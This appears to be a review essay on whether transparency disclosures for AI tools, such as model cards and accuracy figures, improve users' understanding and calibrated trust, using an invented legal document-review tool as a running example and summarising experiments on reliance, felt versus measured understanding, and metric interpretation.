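# Transparency disclosures in AI tools: do they build users' understanding and trust?

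## What these disclosures are and what they are meant to achieve

Many programs that professionals use at work now contain an AI model. A hospital's record system may flag patients at risk of an infection, and a law firm's search software may sort documents by relevance. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, called such software "AI-infused", meaning that users interact directly with its AI features. Suppliers often publish a text that explains how the model works, how accurate it is, what research supports it and where it fails. This text, including any figures and references, is a transparency disclosure. It describes the tool in general and stays the same whatever the user is working on.

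An invented example will serve throughout. A law firm has a tool that reads documents collected for a lawsuit and marks each one relevant or not relevant to the other side's request. A lawyer then accepts or changes the mark. On the help page stands this:

> Our review assistant uses a language model that we trained further on documents from past lawsuits. It compares the wording of each document with your request. It was 95% accurate in our tests. Our 2025 conference paper describes the method. The assistant may do less well on handwritten notes and spreadsheets.

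The text has four components: a description of the model, an accuracy figure, a reference and a stated limitation. The lawyer learns from the description roughly what kind of model the tool uses. She can see the accuracy the supplier measured, but not which documents it used for the test or whose judgement counted as correct. If she does not follow the reference, she learns only that a paper exists. The limitation is the only component relevant to deciding which documents to check again.

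Real disclosures range from a single line to dozens of pages, and the longer ones also cover topics such as licences, data sources and ethical considerations. Most disclosures contain the same four components in some form, and these can be studied separately.

### Output explanations and AI notices

Two other kinds of text are often called transparency. One is the output explanation, an account of why the system gave a particular output. For example, the review tool might highlight the sentence that led it to mark an email relevant. The next email would have a different explanation. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) draws the same distinction between global explanation, a general understanding of how a whole system works, and local explanation, which concerns a single prediction or decision. The guidelines by Amershi and colleagues also separate the two. They advise designers to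 make clear what a system can do, and how well, when the user first meets it. The advice to make clear why the system did what it did comes later, under what to do when something has gone wrong.

The distinction between information about a system and information about a particular output is not always clear. Amershi and colleagues quote a participant's remark about a music app that introduces its suggestions with "we think you'll like" as an example of telling users how well a system works. The phrase appears next to particular songs, but the listener learns only that the suggestions are guesses, and nothing about the songs themselves.

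The other related practice is a notice that states only that AI was involved, such as "AI-generated summary" above a paragraph. Readers learn that a model was used and can draw on what they already believe about AI, but they learn nothing about this model's method, error rate or weaknesses.

### Where the practice came from

The standard disclosure for AI models dates from 2018 and 2019. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM proposed that companies selling AI services over the internet should fill in a common questionnaire about each service. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer in, say, telecommunications tests its own product and gives written assurance that it meets a standard. Suppliers of AI services would report, among other things, the intended use of the service's output, its algorithms, the test data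 and methods, the results, and any known bias or safety risk. Completing a FactSheet would be voluntary at first, and suppliers could add results later but never remove any.

A few months afterwards, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by a team mostly at Google, proposed the model card, a short standard document stating a model's intended use, training data, test results and limits. The team presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to failures in commercial systems that came to light only after the products were in use, above all face-recognition software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women. A card was to be one or two pages long and to break test results down by group. Their worked example, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, names the type of model, gives error rates by age and gender, and warns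 against using the model to judge emotions. The template also has a line for a "paper or other resource for more information". The original design therefore has a place for all four components of the invented disclosure.

Amershi and colleagues, who were mostly at Microsoft, also published their guidelines in 2019, approaching the subject from interface design. They collected 168 recommendations from products, articles and research, reduced them to 18, and had 49 design practitioners check them against 20 products. The first two guidelines cover what the system can do and how often it may make mistakes. Neither requires a document, and a designer could satisfy both with a sentence on the screen.

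Model cards have spread further than other formats, largely because the model-sharing site Hugging Face adopted them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of these cards. By then there were many rival formats, and *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) gathered 37 proposed frameworks. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ethical guidelines with ten model cards and three earlier studies of cards, and found that developers focus on capability and reliability and neglect matters such as fairness and user autonomy.

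Documents in this tradition were seldom meant for people like the lawyer. Puhlfürß and colleagues note that people who use model cards are often developers looking for a model to build into something else. Arnold and colleagues likewise expected the customers for an AI service to be mainly software developers, who know less about machine learning than the supplier's data scientists. Mitchell and colleagues listed a wider range of readers, including policymakers, organisations deciding what to adopt and people affected by a model's decisions, but they left how these readers would interpret and use a card to future work.

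### Four aims and their readers

Writers on disclosure claim a good many benefits for it. Four of them concern the people who read the finished text.

Disclosures meant to build **understanding** are written for the tool's users. Weller describes the aim as giving users a sense of what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict what it might do in unforeseen circumstances. Prediction is a demanding standard. The lawyer would meet it if, after reading the disclosure, she could predict that the tool will probably make mistakes on a scanned page of handwriting.

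**Calibrated trust** is high where the system performs well and low where it performs badly. Disclosures with this aim are again for the user, or for a manager who decides which work to give to the tool. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, treat this aim as central, holding that ideal transparency equips people to decide for themselves whether a system deserves their trust. To do that, people most need to know the system's limits, which suppliers are least forthcoming about. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who both build and use systems of several cooperating AI models. One of them said that a new product usually comes with a list of everything it can do, and very rarely with one of what it cannot.

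**Choice between tools.** Disclosures are also meant to help buyers choose between products and developers choose between components. Both founding proposals made this a major aim. Arnold and colleagues feared what economists call a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and so will not pay for the good ones. A common FactSheet would let buyers compare products. In a law firm, the person comparing tools is probably a head of litigation support or someone in IT, and the lawyer who uses the tool every day may have had no say.

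Auditors and regulators use disclosures for **accountability**, sometimes years after they were written and usually because something has gone wrong. Winecoff and Bogen point out that an outsider can test a model's behaviour but cannot tell from inspecting it how the company developed it, who reviewed it or what risks staff considered. Auditors depend on records made at the time for those facts. Legislators have made some of these disclosures a legal duty. A disclosure can serve this purpose even if no user reads it.

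How much of this happens in practice is uncertain. Along with the 37 frameworks, Winecoff and Bogen examined 22 studies with empirical findings and concluded that evidence directly linking documentation to better governance is limited. The benefits they identified are largely internal to the organisations that build AI. For example, writing the document can prompt developers to think about harms or help teams that rarely meet to talk to one another. Those effects may well be real, but they would not change the lawyer's view of the tool.

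### Where the aims conflict

The full title of the FactSheets proposal includes the words "Increasing Trust in AI Services", which is a reasonable goal only when the service is good. Suppose the review tool marks 30 of every 100 documents wrongly, and an honest disclosure gives that figure. If lawyers who read it trust the tool less than lawyers who do not, and some stop using it, the disclosure has succeeded. An experiment that measured success by higher trust would record a failure. An experiment that pooled a good tool with a bad one might find no average effect, even though readers' trust had moved in the right direction for both tools.

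Suppliers write the disclosures, and they have a reason to prefer the simpler goal. Mei and colleagues tabulated what different parties want from transparency. Those who deploy a system want, among other things, to increase its usage and lead users into some action, while users want to evaluate whether it is trustworthy. Weller similarly distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. When the purpose is to make users comfortable so that they keep using a system, users are the audience and the deployer benefits. He was writing about explanations of single decisions, but the distinction also applies to a help page. If a disclosure raises trust regardless of what it says or whether it is true, the effect is reassurance, but the scores on a trust questionnaire would look the same as if the disclosure had succeeded.

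Arnold and colleagues recognised that a supplier left to choose its own metrics and test conditions may choose flattering ones, so they wanted both standardised. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card is only as good as the integrity of the people who write it, and doubted that any format could soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. Amershi and colleagues dropped "build trust" from the ideas they had collected because they considered it too vague to design for directly.

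Length and format also cause conflicts, though less sinister ones. An auditor wants version numbers, test conditions and a history of changes. If the lawyer is given all that, she may give up before she reaches the line about handwritten notes. Mei and colleagues treat information overload as a way of misleading people, whether or not anyone intends it. One person interviewed by Naik and colleagues would solve this by giving developers the detail and end users a summary that builds trust, but that brings back the goal Amershi and colleagues had rejected. Buyers need every supplier to answer the same questions in the same way, whereas a disclosure that really helps litigators would discuss privilege and document requests, and would look odd next to one for a radiology tool.

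Disclosures may also mislead buyers, because a supplier who lists ten weaknesses can look worse than a rival who lists two, even if the rival found fewer only because it tested less. Asking every supplier the same questions reduces this problem but does not remove it as long as each supplier does its own testing.

### How researchers measure the effects

Disclosures have different aims, so a claim that one "works" means little unless we know what the researchers measured. Six terms need to be distinguished.

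*Felt understanding* is how well users say they understand a system, which researchers measure with a rating scale. In *Comparing Perception of Disclosure of Different Types of Information*, Bracamonte and Isohara described imaginary apps to 183 American crowd workers and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether four kinds of information about the app would be too technical for them. The respondents expected to understand an explanation of the algorithm better than information about how their personal data was handled, where the training data came from or what part humans played. None of them had seen an explanation of the algorithm, so people can evidently feel confident that they would understand a disclosure without having read it.

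*Measured understanding* is how well users answer test questions about a system or predict what it will do. Naik and colleagues list the usual tasks: ranking the features that influence an output, predicting the model's output for a new case, saying what would change if the input changed, and spotting errors. To test the lawyer's understanding of the review tool, one could show her 20 new documents and ask which ones it will get wrong. A simpler question is how many wrong marks she expects among 200 documents. At 95% accuracy, the answer is about ten.

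*Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on a system, an attitude researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Trustworthiness* is how far the system's performance justifies that trust, which researchers can assess by testing the system itself.

*Reliance* is what users do with the system's output, whether they accept, change or reject it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that trust guides whether users intend to rely on a system, but other pressures, such as saving time or reducing workload, also affect whether they do. A lawyer with 40,000 documents and a Friday deadline may accept the tool's marks while thinking poorly of it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether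 people rely on AI appropriately.

*Calibration*, the sixth term, is how closely trust or reliance matches actual performance. To measure it for reliance, researchers need to know which outputs were right. In an invented example, the lawyer goes through 200 marks from the tool, of which 190 are right and 10 are wrong.

| | Lawyer accepts the mark | Lawyer rejects the mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
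| Tool's mark is right | 171 | 19 | 190 |
| Tool's mark is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |

*Overreliance* is accepting wrong outputs, which she does here in 8 out of 10 cases (80%). *Underreliance* is rejecting right outputs, which she does in 19 out of 190 cases (10%). She accepts 90% of the right marks and 80% of the wrong ones, so she can hardly tell them apart. If she could tell them apart perfectly, she would accept all of the right marks and none of the wrong ones.

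Cruder measures don't show this. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. Hers is 179 out of 200, or 89.5%, which looks good. Another measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments in the review, is the accuracy of the final decisions. There are only two possible marks, so rejecting a wrong one yields a right one, and she makes 173 correct decisions, or 86.5%. A colleague who accepted everything without looking would be correct 95% of the time, but with an overreliance rate of 100%. Which of them did better depends on how much harm a wrong mark does, and on whether the firm wants a check on the tool or only the highest score.

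There is a subtler difficulty. A person may agree with a wrong output because she made the same mistake on her own. To separate that from real influence, most recent experiments have participants decide first, then show them the system's answer and let them revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that use only the cases where the person and the system at first disagreed and one of them was right:

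- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the system right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the system wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose the lawyer had first marked all 200 documents herself. She was wrong and the tool was right on 38 of them, and she switched to the tool's answer on 19 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 50%. She was right and the tool was wrong on 5, and she kept her answer on 2, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. Of her 8 cases of overreliance, she gave up a correct answer in only 3. In the other 5, she had already made the same error as the tool. A disclosure might plausibly help with the first 3, but it is harder to see how it would help with these 5, where nothing about the tool's answer seemed odd to her.

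Now suppose she reads the disclosure, grows cautious, and accepts 60% of right marks and 50% of wrong ones. Overreliance has dropped from 80% to 50%, and the disclosure would look effective in a study that reported only that number. But the gap between the two acceptance rates is still ten points. She has become warier of right and wrong marks alike, and now rejects 76 correct marks instead of 19. A result on overreliance therefore means little without the matching figure for underreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

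The example also shows a limit of general texts. The lawyer can use the 95% figure to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to find them. The gap between the two rates can widen only if she learns where errors are most common and can recognise such cases, as she might with handwritten notes. Otherwise she has to find the errors by reading the documents herself.

All these measures assume that an output is either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it. They suit relevance marks but are badly suited to a drafted legal memo, where the lawyer may keep the structure, rewrite two paragraphs and miss one false citation. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the text users keep in their final version, whether they check sources, and how often they catch errors that researchers planted. Few experiments have done this so far. Another weakness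 is that 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks very different from their own work.

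## Written descriptions of how the system works

An attentive reader could infer two possible weaknesses of the tool from the two sentences about the model on the lawyer's help page. If the tool relies on wording, it may miss an email in which two managers discuss a disputed merger under a code name. If it learned from past lawsuits, it may do worse on an unusual kind of dispute. But the lawyer has to work out both points herself, and she can feel well informed after reading the sentences even if she hasn't.

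*From Use to Oversight* (2026), a paper on AI writing assistants, distinguishes a functional mental model, a person's idea of how to use a system, from a structural one, an idea of how it works. A written description of the AI is meant to provide a structural model. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, people who received some instruction on how a music recommender worked formed more accurate ideas of it and were happier with its suggestions. A paragraph on a help page probably teaches less, and many people will read it once or not at all.

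### What readers understand and what they think they understand

In *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021) collected 268 research paper abstracts from academic conferences held between 2017 and 2020, each describing a working system that processes language. They kept the 55 whose systems were for the general public, including language-learning games, news aggregators and search engines for medical topics.

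Four doctoral students in the field used a five-point scale to rate how well each abstract explained the system's task (what it does for the user), function (its components and how they work) and data (its inputs, outputs and what it collects). Ten crowd workers also read each abstract and agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I understand what this system is meant to do" and "I understand how this system works". They then hid the text and tried to distinguish sentences they had just read from sentences in other abstracts.

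Expert ratings are slow to collect, so the team also built automatic measures of two qualities. *Replicability* is how much of what an engineer would need to rebuild the system is in the description. The team could not test that directly, so they estimated how much of the full paper one can recover from its abstract. A language model, GPT-2, reads the abstract and writes the sentences it expects to find in the paper. A program then looks for three-word sequences that occur both in the model's guess and in the real paper. It gives each sequence a weight, which is minus the logarithm of its frequency in a large collection of papers, so a common phrase such as "in this paper" counts for little and a rare technical term for a lot. The score is a fraction:

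> replicability = total weight of the paper's sequences that the model guessed ÷ total weight of all the paper's sequences

In another version, which requires no guessing, a program finds the sentence in the abstract most similar to each sentence in the paper. The score is the average of these similarities, and an abstract full of vague sentences gets a low score.

*Style-appropriateness* measures how close the writing is to ordinary prose. Two copies of GPT-2, one further trained on 100,000 computer-science papers, estimate the probability of each word in the abstract given the words before it. If the further-trained copy gives a word a probability of 4% and the ordinary copy gives it 1%, the ratio is four, and the word counts as academic. The score is the negative sum of the logarithms of these ratios, so plainer texts score higher. Because the formula adds the logarithms instead of averaging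 them, a long academic abstract scores lower than a short one in the same style, which means the measure may partly reflect brevity.

Both measures correlated weakly with the experts' judgments. Plain style correlated at 0.37 with clarity about the task, and the guessing version of replicability correlated at 0.31 with clarity about the function, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

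When the experts thought an abstract explained the task clearly, readers were more likely to feel they understood the task (0.49) and how the system worked (its function; 0.40). Saxon and colleagues call this second link illusory, since even a detailed account of the problem of translating French into Arabic doesn't explain how the translator works. Clarity about the function had no detectable relation to either feeling. Readers of plainer texts were also more likely to feel they understood both the task and the function, but they were no better at recognising what they had just read.

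If this is also true of the help page, the lawyer's sense of knowing how the tool works may come mostly from the plain statement that it marks documents as relevant, and hardly at all from the sentences about the model.

There are reasons to be cautious about that. Saxon and colleagues compared texts about different systems, not different versions of the same text, so the clearly explained tasks may simply have been easier. With 55 texts, a correlation below about 0.27 is hard to tell from chance, and the team tested many pairs of variables. The experts agreed least about function (an average correlation of 0.32, against 0.51 for the task), which can hide a real relationship. The texts were academic abstracts written for other researchers. The crowd workers earned ten cents per abstract and spent an average of 35 seconds on each, including the questions, so many can't have read closely. The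 team acknowledge that recognising a sentence is a poor test of understanding.

In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) used a somewhat better test. They asked 293 German-speaking adults, most of them students, to imagine using two phone apps. One was a weather app, used to decide whether a friend's lemon tree could stay on the balcony overnight. The other was a sleep tracker that recommended getting up half an hour earlier. Some participants saw only the app's output, while others also saw either a short text or a graph designed to carry the same information. The weather text said how many degrees the real temperature might differ from the forecast, and the sleep text listed the recordings behind the recommendation. Participants then chose which of four descriptions best matched how the app worked.

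Participants who read the text picked the right description about 24 percentage points more often than those who saw no explanation, and about 13 points more often than those who saw a graph. So a sentence or two can raise measured understanding. Yet those who read the text did not rate their own understanding significantly higher than those who saw no explanation. Part of the reason may be that ratings averaged 6 out of 7 across the whole sample, which left little room to rise. But felt and measured understanding were almost unrelated overall (correlation 0.13). Felt understanding correlated with satisfaction (0.48), while measured understanding did not. A supplier that surveyed its users about a help page would therefore learn whether they liked it, but very little about whether they understood it.

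Picking a description shortly after reading one is still fairly easy. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, came closer to testing prediction. They built an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four classes, from strong reject to strong accept, by adding up weighted attributes such as test scores. They introduced it to 199 American crowd workers in one of five ways. The control group saw only a page listing the attributes the algorithm considered, the closest the experiment came to a written description. The other groups saw applicants together with the algorithm's decisions. Some of these groups also saw an open-model ("white-box") explanation, a bar chart of how the attributes added up to each decision. Some could change an applicant's attributes and see whether the decision changed.

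Participants then answered 12 questions about whether raising an attribute would help an applicant, which of several changes would help most, and how the algorithm would classify a new applicant. Anyone can guess that higher grades help, so the researchers hid the names of some attributes to test what participants had learned about the algorithm.

| What participants saw | Quiz score (out of 12) | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
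|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples with bar chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable applicants | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable applicants with bar chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

If the other questions resembled the published examples, which have two to four possible answers, guessing alone would earn roughly four points. People therefore learned almost nothing from the list that helped them make predictions. The gain from fixed examples was too small to distinguish from chance, although the paper's text describes it as an improvement. The bar chart added about one correct answer. The chance to experiment added about two, but took nearly five extra minutes. Only experimenting made people feel they understood the system better, even though the bar chart had also improved their answers.

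The gap between perceived and actual understanding also appeared in comparisons between groups of participants. Those with a university degree answered about one more question correctly than the rest but did not feel that they understood more. Participants who were comfortable with technology felt that they understood more, although their scores were no higher.

The lawyer's supplier could not copy the bar chart, because Cheng and colleagues explained a model that adds up 15 attributes, and nobody can draw the same chart for a language model. Each chart also covered only one applicant, so it partly explained an output. Letting users experiment is more practical, since the firm could give the lawyer practice documents whose correct marks are known.

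People can feel that they understand something better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in users of an AI system. They observed 40 people in supervised sessions and tested 107 crowd workers online. Participants played private lenders and studied 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, in a table where shading showed how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. They became less confident that they understood the system once the researchers tested them on it.

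The experiment tested explanations of individual outputs, so it doesn't show how strong the illusion is for general descriptions. But two of the causes that Chromik and colleagues take from the psychological literature fit such descriptions fairly well. People who can name the parts of a complicated thing tend to assume that they know how it works, and "a language model that we trained further on documents from past lawsuits" consists largely of names. People also have no clear idea of what complete understanding of a complicated thing would be. The lawyer will therefore find it harder to check whether she has understood the review tool than whether she knows a filing deadline, unless someone sets her a question, such as which of three documents the tool will probably get wrong.

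### Whether a description changes trust

Cheng and colleagues also measured trust in the admissions algorithm and found almost no difference between the five groups, which averaged between 4.5 and 4.7 on a seven-point scale. In their comments, some participants objected to having an algorithm decide admissions at all. One thought the algorithm reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision", and another wanted to argue their case to an admissions officer. A better description of the algorithm would not answer either objection. It is also not obvious that trust should have risen. The algorithm imitated the judgements of two of the researchers on 100 invented applicants, and working out how it weighed test scores did not tell participants whether those judgements were sound.

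Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, tested whether background reading about AI makes people trust AI tools more. They gave 280 Italian adults one of three texts: a history of AI, an account of its technical characteristics and abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then rated their trust in six imagined tools for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Those who read either text about AI did not differ significantly in trust from those who read the recipe. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because everyone had to answer at least four of six comprehension questions correctly to continue. The tool's purpose mattered far more, with participants trusting insurance tools most and relationship tools least. People who already liked AI gave higher ratings throughout.

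However, none of the texts described the tools that participants rated, so this is weak evidence about a product's own help page. Li and Aral tested a closer case, Google's description of its AI search, and also found no average effect on trust.

An average effect of zero can hide effects that differ between people. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an experiment in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm corrected for harsh and lenient graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to receive one of three messages. The shortest gave only the grade. The middle one also explained that the system had adjusted the grade for the graders' "bias and accuracy" using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". The longest added each peer's raw grade and showed how the system had adjusted them. Learners had also graded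 their own essays, so Kizilcec knew who had expected a higher grade. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Message | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and description | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, description and raw peer grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Overall, the message made no significant difference to trust. Among learners who saw only their grade, those disappointed with it trusted the system much less than those satisfied with it. Among learners who also saw the description, the two groups trusted the system equally. The gap returned among learners who saw the raw grades as well. Kizilcec's explanation is that people examine information about a system only when it gives them a result they did not want, and that they will accept a bad result from a procedure they consider fair.

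That is plausible, and it fits the example of the lawyer, who is most likely to open the help page when the tool marks an obviously important email as irrelevant. But the six groups in the table averaged only 17 people each. Also, probably few learners understood the phrase about expectation maximization. They could understand the claim that the system had corrected for unfair graders, but they had no way to check it.

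*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), an exploratory study of a system that detects emotions, also found that transparency made some participants think the system was more accurate and others think it was less accurate.

Trust seems to follow felt understanding more closely than actual understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote explanations to accompany charts about an AI system's decisions. The explanations raised both felt understanding and trust, and the people whose felt understanding rose most also gained the most trust. The experiment did not vary felt understanding separately, so it could not establish that felt understanding caused the rise in trust. The correlations from Saxon and colleagues show the same pattern, however. Readers of abstracts that explained the task clearly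 were more inclined to believe that the system could perform it accurately (0.33), although a clear explanation of a task is not evidence of accuracy. In the admissions experiment, participants who were comfortable with technology felt they understood more, though they did not score higher, and they also trusted the algorithm more.

None of these experiments compared trust in a good system and a bad one with the same description, so they can't show whether trust moved closer to what the system deserved. A description of the method gives the lawyer little help in judging how much trust the review tool deserves, because the sentence about comparing wording could be true of both an accurate tool and an inaccurate one.

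### Detail and format in notices of AI use

Two newsroom studies from 2026 varied the amount of information in a disclosure and its form. Both concern notices that AI helped produce a news article, so the results apply to descriptions of AI tools only by analogy.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, recruited 40 people to read short articles on politics and lifestyle. Everyone first read articles with no notice. One group then read articles with a one-line notice, for example that an AI tool had largely generated the text. The other group's notice was a paragraph that listed the steps in which AI was used, stated that a human editor had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers told everyone to read the notices, but six people missed them in at least one session, which left 34 for the analysis.

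The one-line notice did not measurably reduce trust. With the detailed notice, trust in lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 to 9.2 on a 15-point questionnaire, while trust in political articles stayed the same. Half of participants said they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet after reading articles without a notice, compared with 44% after one-line notices and 28% after detailed ones. The drop to 28% narrowly missed statistical significance, but the drop to 22% for articles written mostly by AI was significant. Readers used more tokens to check sources when they saw either kind of notice. In interviews, most of them said they checked because the topic interested them, so the extra checking may not reflect distrust.

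Everyone read the articles without notices first, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the decline, but it would also have affected the one-line group, whose trust held up. A more serious problem is that the detailed notices differed from the short ones in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the short notice mentioned "an extra layer" in the editing process, while the long one listed content structuring, language refinement and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers might reasonably have concluded from the longer list that AI had done more of the work than they had assumed, and trusted the article less as a result. About two thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version.

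In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) showed 32 participants notices that presented the same facts in four formats: a paragraph, a chatbot with ready-made questions, and two kinds of timeline. One timeline listed in order what the journalist and ChatGPT had each done. The other was organized by the fixed stages of news production, from story idea to publication, and showed who had done what at each stage.

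The written paragraph did worst of the four formats at showing the specific steps, and readers rated it less clear than the timeline of who did what. They found the chatbot the most thorough but the hardest to understand, and they spent about 150 seconds on it, compared with 110 to 116 seconds on each of the others. The paragraph did no worse than the other formats on some questions, including how helpful the notice was and how well it showed who had contributed what.

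The timelines were clearer than the paragraph, but they gave readers a more distorted impression of how much of the work AI had done. The timeline of who did what made mostly human articles seem more AI-made than they were, and the timeline of stages made mostly AI articles seem more human. Readers' ratings were again an unreliable guide, since the format they called clearest also misled more of them about the human-written articles.

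This is compatible with Hein and colleagues' finding that text beat graphs, because the content was different. A series of steps is easy to show on a timeline, while "the real temperature may differ by three degrees" is easier to understand from a sentence than from a shaded band around a curve. The lawyer's tool needs both kinds of content. A diagram could show that the tool reads a document, compares it with the request and leaves the final mark to her, but it would be an awkward way to tell her about code names.

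### Whether too much information confuses

Saxon and colleagues began from a warning in a 2011 article by Wolter Pieters on explanation and trust in security and AI. On their reading, "too much information" about a decision system makes people understand and trust it less. They call this the confusion effect. They worried that if openness reduces trust, suppliers have a reason to say little.

A proper test would compare a short description of a system with a longer one that includes everything in the short one, using a quiz afterwards on what the system will do. None of the studies above did this. Their evidence is indirect, and most of it does not support the warning.

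In Saxon and colleagues' own data, abstracts with more technical content were associated with slightly more trust in the system's performance (0.29). Readers of those abstracts were less likely to call the system's task ethical (−0.35), which the team found puzzling and thought might be an artefact of how they built the measure. They found no sign that clarity about the system's function left readers feeling more confused, but all 55 texts were abstracts, which are rarely long enough to overload readers.

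Kizilcec's result is hard to interpret, although it looks like better evidence. Among disappointed learners, trust was lowest with the longest message, and learners who received that message also rated their understanding lower than those who received the description alone. But the longest message added only raw peer grades, with nothing further about how the algorithm worked. Learners who see each of the low grades behind a poor mark may be annoyed without being confused, and Kizilcec himself suggests that the raw grades drew attention back to the bad result. His trust score is also an average of four ratings, one of which is how well learners felt they understood the grading, so any fall in felt understanding automatically lowers the score.

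Texts that are hard to follow do not always lower trust either. Participants in a study by Guidi and colleagues rated the technical account of AI 3.2 out of 5 for comprehensibility, the history 4.2 and the tiramisu recipe 4.6. They trusted the imagined tools about equally after all three.

The bar chart in the admissions experiment is the clearest case of added information about a mechanism. It raised quiz scores but not felt understanding, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's complexity made people underrate what they had learned. If the experiment had relied on ratings alone, the chart would have seemed useless. Something similar may explain other reports of confusion. A person who feels less sure of herself after reading a fuller description may have discovered how much she did not know, as the lenders did when Chromik and colleagues examined them. That is an improvement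 for someone who has to decide which documents to check.

"Too much information" can mean that a text is too long to finish or too technical to follow, and better writing can fix both problems. It can also mean that readers learned something true and disliked it, which may be why trust fell after the detailed newsroom notices. A supplier that shortened its disclosure because users disliked what it said would be withholding information they wanted.

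Longer descriptions take more time. The participants who learned most about the admissions algorithm spent about 12 minutes on it and the quiz, compared with five for the control group. One compromise is a short text with a link to more detail. In interviews, eight of the 11 newsroom participants who preferred the one-line notice asked for something like this, but nobody measured how many would open the link, and a user short of time, like the lawyer with her Friday deadline, may well skip it.

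## Accuracy figures and other metrics

The lawyer can read "It was 95% accurate in our tests" in a few seconds, and unlike the sentences about the model, it is directly relevant to how far she should trust the tool. But to use it, she has to know what the supplier counted and which documents it tested the tool on.

### What one percentage leaves out

Suppose the supplier tested the tool on 10,000 documents, of which 200 were relevant. The tool flagged 80% of the relevant documents and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest.

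| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all documents that the tool marked correctly. Here it is (160 + 9,310) ÷ 10,000, or 94.7%, which the supplier can fairly round to 95%. But only 160 of the 650 flagged documents are relevant, about one in four. A tool that flagged nothing would mark all 9,800 irrelevant documents correctly and score 98%.

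This happens because only 2% of the documents are relevant (the base rate), so accuracy mostly reflects how the tool treats the other 98%. If the tool had missed all 200 relevant documents and made the same 490 false flags, its accuracy would have dropped only to 93.1%.

Researchers therefore split the figure up:

- *Recall*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of relevant documents that the tool finds: 160 of 200, or 80%.
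- *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged documents that are relevant: 160 of 650, or 25%.
- *Specificity* is the share of irrelevant documents that the tool leaves alone: 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%.

If the lawyer reads only what the tool flags, she can use recall to judge how much she will miss and precision to judge how much of her reading will be wasted. She probably cares more about recall, since failing to hand over a relevant document can get her client into trouble with the court, while reading an irrelevant email takes a minute.

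Precision also changes from one lawsuit to the next, even if the tool's recall and specificity stay the same. In a dispute where 2,000 of the 10,000 documents are relevant, the tool flags 1,600 documents correctly and 400 wrongly, so its precision is 80%. Its accuracy, the figure given on the help page, falls to 92%, even though a flagged document is now far more likely to be relevant. The lawyer could work out what to expect from recall, specificity and a rough idea of how many documents in her own case are relevant, but not from the 95% accuracy figure alone.

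### How people respond to a stated accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 American crowd workers to predict whether people on speed dates would want to see the other person again. For each of 40 dates, participants read about the couple, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some saw no accuracy figure for the model. The others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier data. The researchers had built four models with those test results, so the figures were true. All four models made the same predictions about the 40 dates, so any difference in behaviour came from the stated figure.

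Halfway through the study, participants learned how well they and the model had done. The model had been right 80% of the time, regardless of its stated accuracy.

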